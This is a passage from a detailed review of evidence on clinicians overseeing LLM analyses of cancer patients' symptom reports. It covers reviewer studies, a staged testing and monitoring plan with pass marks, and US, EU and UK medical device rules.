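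Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's reasoning helps doctors spot and correct its errors. Their figures support this only weakly, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Part of the advantage of step-by-step output came from more accurate advice, which was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis in a list. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but they found no significant effect when they included only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format.

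In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed doctors a model's suggested diagnoses before showing them its reasoning. At West China Hospital in Chengdu, 28 doctors each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They diagnosed each patient first from the admission record alone, again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning.

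The list helped recently qualified doctors and doctors from other specialties so much that their scores no longer differed significantly from the haematologists'. The haematologists, who had done well on their own, didn't improve significantly. Adding the reasoning made no significant difference for any group.

When the right diagnosis was missing from the model's list, doctors' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't change this. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that wrong output misleads doctors. However, they grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, and a list without the right diagnosis can hardly help a doctor find it. Much of the effect may therefore come from the list failing to help doctors rather than misleading them. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 46 and a 95% interval from 6 to 5,868.

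The doctors gave lower ratings to output that had missed the diagnosis, but they did so after learning the right answer. The ratings therefore don't show whether the doctors could have recognized bad advice before they knew the diagnosis.

### When doctor and model do better together

The strongest evidence for review comes from cardiology. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 patients whom doctors had referred to a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists, from a pool of nine, assessed each patient's test results. One of the two, chosen at random, could also read an assessment by AMIE, an experimental Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ask the system questions in a chat window. A subspecialist then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist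 had access to AMIE.

| | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subspecialist preferred this assessment | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The subspecialists called the remaining 20.6% of comparisons a tie. AMIE helped most with omissions, which reviewers otherwise find so hard to notice.

The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations for seven patients (6.5% of AMIE's cases). In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that didn't appear in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. In another, two tests gave different values for how well the heart was pumping, and AMIE's output treated one of them as wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both values were correct because the patient had received treatment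 between the tests. AMIE's input didn't include the test dates needed to identify this explanation.

O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists catch most of the hallucinations. This is plausible, but the trial doesn't measure it. The 6.5% counts only hallucinations that the cardiologists reported, so it leaves out any they missed. The blinded comparison is better evidence because it includes any mistakes the cardiologists didn't catch. About one in eight assessments made with AMIE still contained a significant error, and the published results don't separate AMIE's errors from the cardiologists' own.

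The trial's conditions were also unusually good for review, because the cardiologists knew the field, had the original scans as well as the reports, and wrote the final assessment themselves. The newly qualified nurse with sixty approvals has none of these advantages. The trial used old records, left out the patient's history and physical examination, and drew its cases, cardiologists and subspecialists from one centre. Google researchers co-wrote the paper.

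*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial with real patients. To look for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared the clinical notes of doctors who had its help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. The researchers see this as compelling evidence that doctors kept their own judgement. However, the notes would also look alike if doctors mostly ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

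### When reviewers make good output worse

A reviewer can also make the advice worse. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 would have scored much higher by submitting its answers unchanged. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4, 74% for doctors with only their usual references, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

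The researchers suggested that the doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck with their first idea or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations. If poor prompts were the cause, some doctors never saw the good answer, rather than seeing and rejecting it. A clinic that gives every nurse a finished analysis avoids that problem but not the other two.

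Later results are less one-sided. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which access to GPT-4 improved doctors' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5%. In Wu and colleagues' study, doctors' plans improved with GPT-5.4 but left out some of its good suggestions. In Madrid, the doctors' first diagnosis differed from the assistant's in 16 of the 89 consultations in which the assistant was right (18%), nearly twice the rejection rate in the worked example.

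The same group of clinicians can rely on a model too much in some cases and too little in others. Telling them to trust it less would probably prevent some errors but lead them to reject more good advice, and telling them to trust it more would do the reverse. To reduce both problems, they have to get better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

Sánchez suggests why this is easier in some tasks than in others. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks on a mammogram, but checking a model's proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits a finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It favours analyses of symptom data that point to the form entry behind each statement. The nurse can then check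 "weight down 3.6 kg" in seconds and spend her time deciding whether the patient needs a swallowing assessment.

All these experiments used models that newer ones now outperform. The newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for them.

### The work of checking

Checking a recommendation takes up time that the model was supposed to save. In Madrid, consultations with the assistant took 11% longer. The cardiologists said that AMIE saved time in about half of their cases and caused delays in 19%, but nobody timed their work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of AI-drafted replies on a patient portal, which found that errors and unnecessary detail can give doctors more editing to do. The scoping review of patient messaging found inconsistent time savings in live pilots,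 although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload.

Tang and Xie (2026) interviewed 16 haematology nurses at a Chinese hospital for *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*. The nurses said that an LLM helped them give patients information faster and more consistently, but that they had to oversee what it produced. They also felt that their responsibilities had changed and that the work demanded more professional knowledge. Analyses of symptoms would probably need closer checking than patient education does, because a mistake could delay treatment.

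If each review takes two minutes, 1,000 reviews take about 33 hours. If reviewers catch 30 errors in that time, they spend more than an hour per error. That may well be worth it when the error is an undetected infection, but it is hard to justify for a clumsy sentence about diet.

### Five ways to arrange review

A clinic can have staff sign off on every recommendation, have them judge each case before they see the model's recommendation, add a second reviewer, check a random sample, or review only high-risk cases. The table applies to each option the earlier assumptions that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that each reviewer independently catches 60% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 10% of the good ones.

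| Arrangement | Reviews | Wrong ones acted on | Right ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Sign-off on every output | 1,000 | 20 | 95 |
| Judging first, if it raises the share caught to 80% | 1,000 | 10 | 95 |
| Second reviewer checks what the first accepted | 1,875 | 8 | about 180 |
| Second reviewer checks what the first rejected | 1,125 | 32 | about 10 |
| Random sample of 100, checked before anyone acts | 100 | 47 | about 10 |
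| 200 high-risk cases that include 30 of the errors | 200 | 32 | 17 |

Requiring sign-off on every output is the easiest arrangement to write into a policy, but it is also the most likely to lead to people signing without careful review. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study worked this way, so the 60% figure may be too favorable.

Judging first means the nurse reads the form and records her own view, such as "call today", before she sees the model's recommendation. The tumour board in Mainz worked in this order. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a method of supervising trainee doctors in which the trainees state their own reasoning before they see the AI's advice. The nurse then has a judgement to defend, and any disagreement with the model is visible. She also has to read the whole form, so the model's recommendation is only a second opinion. The 80% in the table is only an illustration,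 because none of the experiments above randomly assigned reviewers to judge first or to read the model's output first.

A second reviewer can be used to catch more errors or to keep good advice from being rejected, and the table shows how much the results differ. Both rows assume that the two reviewers judge independently, but someone who sees a colleague's approval may well look less carefully. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A second human reader may impress jurors but isn't always the best use of staff. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

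Sampling shows how the system is doing overall, which staff can't easily see from one patient at a time. Sánchez recounts how hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis-warning model before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study then found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A clinic's sample therefore has to include patients for whom the model recommended nothing. Sampling stops very few errors, however, and can miss rare ones altogether. If five of the 1,000 recommendations are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 59% chance of containing none of them.

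In the table's example, reviewing only high-risk cases stops more errors per review than sign-off does. It stops 18 errors with 200 reviews, while sign-off stops 30 with 1,000. Reviewers with a shorter queue might also catch more than 60%. The benefit depends on who decides which cases are high-risk. If the model decides, the patient whose cough it overlooked won't be on the list. The actionable readings that Sentinel missed would have gone unreviewed for the same reason. Fixed thresholds missed far fewer, so a clinic could use simple rules to choose the cases and add every form with free text.

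The experiments above mostly concern clinicians who could see the model's output for every case, so the argument for sampling or high-risk review rests mainly on arithmetic like this. A clinic can, however, replace the assumed 60% with its own estimate. It could add invented patients whose recommendations contain known errors to the queue, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation, and count how many of those recommendations the staff stop. If they stopped 24 of 40, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, and some of the invented patients should have correct recommendations, so that the clinic also learns how often its reviewers reject good advice.

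## Testing in stages, from old records to patient outcomes

A hospital can't measure how many of the model's errors its staff catch until they are using it, and by then a missed error can reach a patient. Careful hospitals therefore test in stages and accept a little more risk at each one. They begin with old records, where nothing the model writes can affect anyone's care. In silent testing, they run the model on live data but don't show staff the output. A few staff then use it under close supervision, and a controlled trial compares patients treated with and without it. If the hospital adopts the model, it continues to monitor it for as long as staff rely on it.

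Few of the studies described so far got past the early stages. Sentinel and the cardiology system AMIE were tested on old records, and the Mainz tumour board tried two models on 17 current patients.

### A plan with pass marks

Suppose 400 patients each send a cancer clinic a symptom form every week, and about 20 of them need a call the same day. Nurses now read every form. The clinic wants a model to flag the urgent forms and write an analysis of each. The staff agree on this plan before anyone sees the model's output.

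| Stage | Question | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | Does the model find the patients who needed a call? | It misses no more than 7 of 150 urgent forms | It rates an emergency as needing no action |
| Silent testing for 8 weeks | Does it still find them on live forms, and how many alerts does it raise? | It finds as large a share as before, with at most 60 alerts a week | It attaches an analysis to the wrong patient |
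| Supervised use with 50 patients for 4 weeks | Do nurses work well with it? | They stop 32 of 40 planted errors and spend no more time per form than before | A patient comes to serious harm after staff follow wrong advice |
| Controlled trial | Do patients do better? | Emergency visits fall and deaths don't rise | An interim check finds clearly more deaths or emergency admissions with the model |
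| Monitoring | Does it still work? | It passes the 150-form test again after every change | Two urgent forms turn up in a month's sample of 100 unflagged ones |

The staff choose the pass marks before testing because people who have spent months setting up a system can usually find a reason to accept any score it gets.

For the test on old records, the clinic needs about eight weeks' worth of forms to get 150 urgent ones. If the model finds 143 of them (95.3%), the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 98%. One more miss would put the lower end just below 90%, the lowest rate the staff are willing to risk. A smaller test would be much less precise. If the model found 29 of 30 urgent forms, the interval would run from 83% to 99%. If the model fails, the clinic can test it again with a better prompt, but only on forms that nobody looked at while rewriting the prompt.

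Silent testing reveals problems that testing on old records misses. Old records have usually been cleaned up, whereas live forms can arrive incomplete, more than once or in the middle of the night. The clinic also learns how many alerts to expect. The limit of 60 a week is the number of calls its nurses can make. If 19 of those 60 alerts are truly urgent, about one in three will be right. Nobody acts on the output during silent testing, so the model can't affect what happens to patients.

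During a silent test, the model may flag an emergency that the nurses have overlooked, and the clinic could hardly leave that patient at home to keep the test clean. The plan should therefore name a doctor outside the nursing team who reads the emergency flags each day, steps in when necessary and records each intervention. A few months of silent testing at a single hospital could have shown how many cases the widely used sepsis-warning model missed.

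Supervised use tests the staff as much as the model. Fifty patients will send about 200 forms in four weeks. Perhaps ten of those will be urgent, which is too few to measure how often the model misses an urgent form. But the clinic can time the nurses and count how many planted errors they stop. During this stage, the nurses record their own decision before they see the model's, and the old alarm rules stay on.

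### Why one clinic cannot run the trial alone

In Basch and colleagues' 2015 trial, 41% of patients in usual care visited an emergency room, compared with 34% of those who reported their symptoms. The number of patients each group needs in order to detect a difference like this is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with an emergency visit in the two groups, and the constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If p₁ is 41% and p₂ is 34%, n is about 750.

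The clinic's nurses already read patients' symptom reports, so the model has to improve on an emergency-visit rate of 34%. To detect a reduction to 31%, the trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group. It would need more if it randomized nurses or clinics instead of patients, because patients who share a nurse tend to receive similar care.

A clinic with 400 patients can't show by itself that the system helps patients live longer or stay out of hospital. It could join a trial with many centres, or it could adopt the system on a narrower claim that its own data could support, for example that nurses find the same urgent patients in less time.

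### Reporting guidelines and approval

Researchers have written several frameworks for studies of this kind. Of the four best known, three are reporting guidelines, which list the information a published study should include. The fourth, QUEST, is a guide to having people rate an LLM's output.

| Framework | Where it applies | What it asks for, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Studies that develop, tune or evaluate an LLM, including tests on old records | The model's version, the prompts, the source and dates of the data, who graded the output and how well they agreed |
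| QUEST (2024) | Any stage at which people rate the output | Ratings of information quality, understanding and reasoning, style of expression, safety and harm, and trust, with a plan for choosing and training the raters |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | The first small-scale use in live care | Who used the system, how often they departed from its advice and why, what errors occurred and what changed during the study |
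| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomized trials | The system's version, how staff handled missing or poor input, how the output fed into decisions, and an analysis of errors |

Silent testing fits TRIPOD-LLM better than DECIDE-AI, because staff don't use the output.

None of the four sets a pass mark. A paper could satisfy every item in TRIPOD-LLM while reporting that the model missed half of all emergencies. The Taichung reviewers could have followed QUEST and still not looked for missed declines.

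Approval is a separate decision that each hospital makes for itself, though a regulator may also be involved. According to *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, Duke University's health system reviews a tool's clinical value, safety, fairness and usability as well as its technical performance. A tool that does well in a demonstration must then also do well on Duke's own patient data and in its own clinics. Duke does not proceed if the answers are unclear or the risks outweigh the benefits. A good published report makes such a review easier but can't replace it, because the report describes patients from elsewhere.

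DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI predate ChatGPT, so neither has an item on prompts. A team testing an LLM should borrow that item from TRIPOD-LLM. Because the guidelines change, a clinic should get the current version of each from its group's website when it writes its plan. TRIPOD-LLM is a living document that its group plans to revise as models develop, and CONSORT, the general trial checklist that CONSORT-AI extends, had a new edition in 2025.

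### Penda Health, from an audit to a randomized trial

The experience of Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, shows how a result can change between stages. Penda began with reminders from fixed decision trees, which couldn't handle the variety of patients its clinicians saw. It then built AI Consult, an LLM tool that commented on a visit when the clinician asked it to. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes an internal safety audit of 100 randomly selected cases from this period. The audit and other early analyses gave Penda's quality team the confidence to develop the tool further.

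An audit of 100 cases can reveal common faults but not rare ones. As a rule of thumb, if none of n cases shows a problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So even if an audit of 100 cases finds no harmful advice, the model could still be giving it in about 3% of cases.

The second version of Penda's GPT-4o safety check ran automatically while the clinician typed. Normand and colleagues cite the study of this version, which covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the check. Penda conducted the study with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

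A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged which of them had a treatment failure within 14 days.

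Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. The odds ratio adjusted for clinic and clinician was 0.77, in the tool's favour, but its 95% interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The raw results were slightly worse with the tool, but the adjusted result favours it. This may be because the clinics contributed very unevenly to the two groups. The Kawangware clinic, for example, supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while Langata supplied 64 and 221. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. Either way, the effect was small. Agweyu and colleagues estimated it at between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more for every 1,000 patients.

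### Why fewer errors did not mean fewer treatment failures

The tool did improve what clinicians wrote. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the note as a whole to be good were about 70% higher with AI Consult. But the tool comments on those notes, so an improvement should be easiest to find there. The researchers found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they examined, such as antibiotics for feverish patients or new diagnoses of high blood pressure, although some of these groups were small.

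One possible reason is that clinicians often didn't take the advice. AI Consult raises a red alert when the model flags something in the notes as possibly wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

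The panel thought the clinician's response to the advice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians fully accepted the advice in only 195 cases, so in at least 521 the panel must have faulted them for setting aside some or all of it. Laboratory studies of automation bias would lead a clinic to worry instead about clinicians following bad advice. A silent test of AI Consult would have measured the quality of the advice but couldn't have predicted how many clinicians would ignore it.

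There are other explanations. Treatment failures were rarer than the researchers expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would elsewhere. Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear.

The trial supports a narrower claim about safety than its publicity makes. The abstract describes the assistance as safe, as does NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news item from an English research centre involved in the work. Independent reviewers found that none of the 33 serious adverse events resulted from the tool. By the 3/n rule, though, a tool that seriously harmed one patient in 1,600 could have produced no such case among 4,693 people. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial couldn't detect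 rare severe harms. They report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The panel also reviewed only red alerts, so it didn't assess problems for which the model raised no alert.

AI Consult worked from notes that a clinician typed during a visit after questioning the patient, not from symptoms that patients reported from home, and its trial excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival. The randomized trial of a chatbot for specialist referrals collected patients' own accounts, but before an appointment rather than between visits. PRO-TECT and ACCOMPLISH tested regular reports from home without an LLM. None of these trials combined an LLM with regular reports from home, so a clinic that wants to know whether an LLM improves home monitoring has to extrapolate from trials of one or the other.

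### The Duke triage line

The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is using AI on patients' telephone calls, which are much closer to symptom data. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute will extend an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

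Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, reports that the share fell from 75% before to 26% after. The agent, Sage, built by Ellipsis Health, collects details from callers and filters out non-clinical requests. It is projected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about half a full-time post at each location.

These figures measure workload. Yesil doesn't report how many urgent calls the agent failed to pass on, and warns that fewer calls to nurses don't mean safer decisions. A patient on chemotherapy who rings about an appointment and mentions feeling "a bit hot" may have a life-threatening infection, and the agent could mistake the call for a routine one.

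These figures could mean very different results for patients. Of every 1,000 calls, 490 that used to go straight to a nurse no longer do. If all 490 callers wanted to change an appointment, the pilot is a clear success. But if 1% of them had urgent symptoms, about five urgent callers in every 1,000 didn't reach a nurse directly. Some of them may have reached one a few minutes later, but we can't tell from the share of calls alone how many did or how long they waited.

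Nurses could check this fairly easily by listening to a random sample of the calls that the agent handled without them and counting the urgent ones. If none of 300 such calls were urgent, the true rate would probably be below 1%. The institute could also compare how long callers with a fever waited for a nurse before and after the change.

Duke may well have made such checks, given the standards it describes for approving tools. It has also tested another LLM tool, Scout, in stages. Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health's answer to EHR information overload* describes how Scout summarizes a patient's whole record and links each statement to its source. Duke tried Scout with about 100 physicians and ran a randomized trial before offering it to every physician who completed the training. Duke's chief digital officer said that clinicians in the trial finished tasks about 40% faster, though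 the trial had not yet been peer reviewed. That trial also measured effort more than outcomes, and summarizing a record for a doctor who then reads it is less risky than deciding which callers speak to a nurse. Another cancer centre thinking of copying the triage line should first ask how many urgent calls it missed.

### Why monitoring has to continue

A system that passed every test can stop working well if the supplier replaces the model, even though the screen looks the same. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and they describe their results as a benchmark for that time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A newer version will probably be better on average but may still be worse at recognizing dehydration. The clinic in the plan should require notice of any change, repeat its 150-form test and run the new version silently beside the old one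 for a while.

Patients and treatments change too. Suppose the clinic tested its model mainly on people having chemotherapy and then starts treating more patients with immunotherapy. Moderate diarrhoea during chemotherapy often settles with simple medicines, but during immunotherapy it can be the start of dangerous bowel inflammation. The forms would look the same as before, but the model's usual advice would be wrong for some of the patients on immunotherapy.

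Ordinary software faults can also change who uses a system. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult. The researchers noticed and corrected it, but they were watching closely for departures from the trial plan, which a busy clinic might not do.

Many hospitals would rely on staff to report problems, but staff may do so less over time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an LLM assistant that a university hospital built into its records system. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations over five months. That was about six times as many per month as in the pilot, but the volume of feedback fell. Yuksel suggests that people volunteer fewer reports once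 a tool becomes routine, and recommends using automated monitoring as well. A manager who saw only the falling number of reports might conclude that the assistant was improving.

Random samples don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but small ones detect changes slowly. If the model in the plan finds 19 of the 20 urgent patients each week and flags 60 forms, it leaves one urgent form among 340 unflagged ones. A monthly sample of 100 unflagged forms would then contain two or more urgent ones about once in 28 months, so treating that result as an alarm would cause few false alarms. But if the model worsened and missed seven of the 20 urgent patients every week, the sample would trigger an alarm in only about six months out of ten, and dozens of patients could go without a call before it did.

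The clinic can find serious misses faster by starting with the patients who came to harm. After each emergency admission, a nurse reads the patient's last form and the model's analysis of it, and judges whether the form should have led to a call. This takes a few minutes per admission and covers the cases where mistakes are most likely. It will miss patients who suffered at home without going to hospital, so the clinic still needs the random sample. The clinic can also keep the old alarm rules running in the background and have someone review any form that the rules flag and the model doesn't.

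Someone must also have the authority to switch the system off, and the clinic needs a way to carry on without it. In the plan, nurses go back to reading all 400 forms. If the clinic has since cut their hours because the model saved so much time, it may no longer have enough nursing time to stop using the model.

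## Rules on when staff may use the analyses

Staff might not be allowed to use a model even if it passes every test in the clinic's plan. Medical device law governs what the supplier must show before selling the software, privacy law governs who may receive patients' data, and the hospital decides which staff may use the product and for what. Whether device law applies depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do, so the same LLM can be part of a medical device in one product but not in another.

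### Four American conditions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption. Software has to meet all of them:

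- Input: it doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals or patterns from sensors such as a heart monitor.
- Content: it displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
- Audience: it supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Independent review: its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation herself, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

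A company can sell software that meets all four criteria without asking the FDA for permission. Nurses count as health professionals. Dietitians should too if a state licenses, registers or certifies them, although the FDA's list of examples doesn't name them.

Independent review is the hardest condition for an LLM to meet. The FDA recommends that makers describe their software's intended users and patients, the data it needs, how they developed and tested it, and how well it performed. The output should also show which data are missing or unexpected.

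In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has enough time and training to review its suggestions. But she can't tell which parts of the record the software used, which variables mattered most, or whether the test data were independent of the training data. The FDA therefore treats the software as a device.

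An LLM product could easily fail for the same reasons. Linking each statement to an entry on the patient's form would show the nurse its source, but not why the model advised that a call could wait until Thursday. The model can generate a reason, but that reason may not reflect how it produced the advice. The FDA allows makers to meet the condition in other ways, so it is hard to predict how the agency would judge a particular product.

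### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 version, and made a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency didn't seek public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The guidance isn't binding, and it mentions AI only as one example of a method that a maker might describe.

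The biggest change is for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers a specific instruction to be more than support for a professional's judgement, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may now suggest one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

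The FDA still accepts ranked lists of options, which seem to leave more of the decision to the professional. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists gives some reason to doubt that lists are safer.

The FDA also reduced the detail that makers need to give about their methods, and clarified that separate readings, such as routine vital signs, generally don't form a "pattern". According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), it removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of what counts as a recommendation. Both still matter for independent review. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that makers now have more flexibility on time pressure. However, makers of urgent alerts gain little from the change. The FDA still states that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the independent-review condition, because the professional is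 unlikely to have time to check it.

### A summary, an alert and advice to the patient

The table applies the four conditions to three products that a cancer clinic might buy.

| Condition | Summary of ePRO scores for a nurse | Urgent alert to a nurse | Advice sent straight to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Met | Met, unless it analyzes frequent sensor readings | Met, with the same exception |
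| Content | Met | Met | Met |
| Audience | Met, if it leaves the decision to her | Not met, because it gives a specific directive | Not met, because the patient isn't a professional |
| Independent review | Depends on what the product shows her | Not met, because she has too little time | Not met, because no professional reviews it |
| Medical device? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

A summary such as "Nausea up from 1 to 3 in a week, weight down 3 kg in two weeks" is the easiest case. The FDA counts symptoms as medical information and gives patient summaries as an example of acceptable output. Weekly weights seem to count as separate readings, unlike hourly oxygen readings, which the agency treats as a pattern. The summary could also list options for the nurse to consider, such as a phone call or a dietitian referral.

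The FDA's examples of devices that issue alerts include software that detects sepsis and notifies a professional, and software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure. An LLM that alerted a nurse to contact a patient within the hour would very likely be a device too. None of the examples covers software that ranks symptom forms for a nurse who can call only some of the patients, but this ranking works more like an alert than a summary.

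Software that advises patients directly is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. The FDA has reviewed UpDoc, an app that gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions under a plan specified by their healthcare provider, according to its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that an LLM handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm works out the dose, which gives the LLM a much narrower role than deciding what a vomiting patient should do that night.

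If a nurse must approve each message before it goes out, the maker could argue that the software advises her and not the patient. Her approval could then help keep the product outside medical device law, even if she takes only three seconds to give it.

The FDA is considering a different way to judge the risk of generative AI, which includes LLMs. A discussion paper from August 2026 would place each function on two scales, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). One runs from giving information to directing or taking action, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. In the paper's examples, as reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is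 high-risk, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive. These ideas are not yet rules, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper isn't draft guidance either.

### European Union

The EU has no matching exemption for software whose advice a professional can review. Software that only stores or displays forms generally isn't a device, but software that analyzes them to guide a patient's care generally is. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent assessor called a notified body must be involved before the product goes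 on sale.

The summary for the nurse could therefore be exempt from review in the United States but require review by a notified body in Europe if its maker intends her to use it in treatment decisions. An alert for possible sepsis would probably fall into a higher risk class. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Rule 11, so a buyer should check which version applies.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. A supplier can't necessarily avoid these duties by stating a modest purpose for its product. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes Commission guidance under which a regulated product can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, not just because of its stated purpose.

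The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for each review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

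These high-risk duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm CMS, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the standalone uses, so some telephone triage systems may have to comply by the earlier date. The Medical Device Regulation already applies to software that counts as a medical device.

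### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices under 2002 regulations based on older EU law. Much software falls into the lowest class, where the maker itself declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. The agency has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

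Software that writes summaries is more likely to count as a medical device in Britain than in the United States. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, a product that uses generative AI to summarize is likely to be a medical device.

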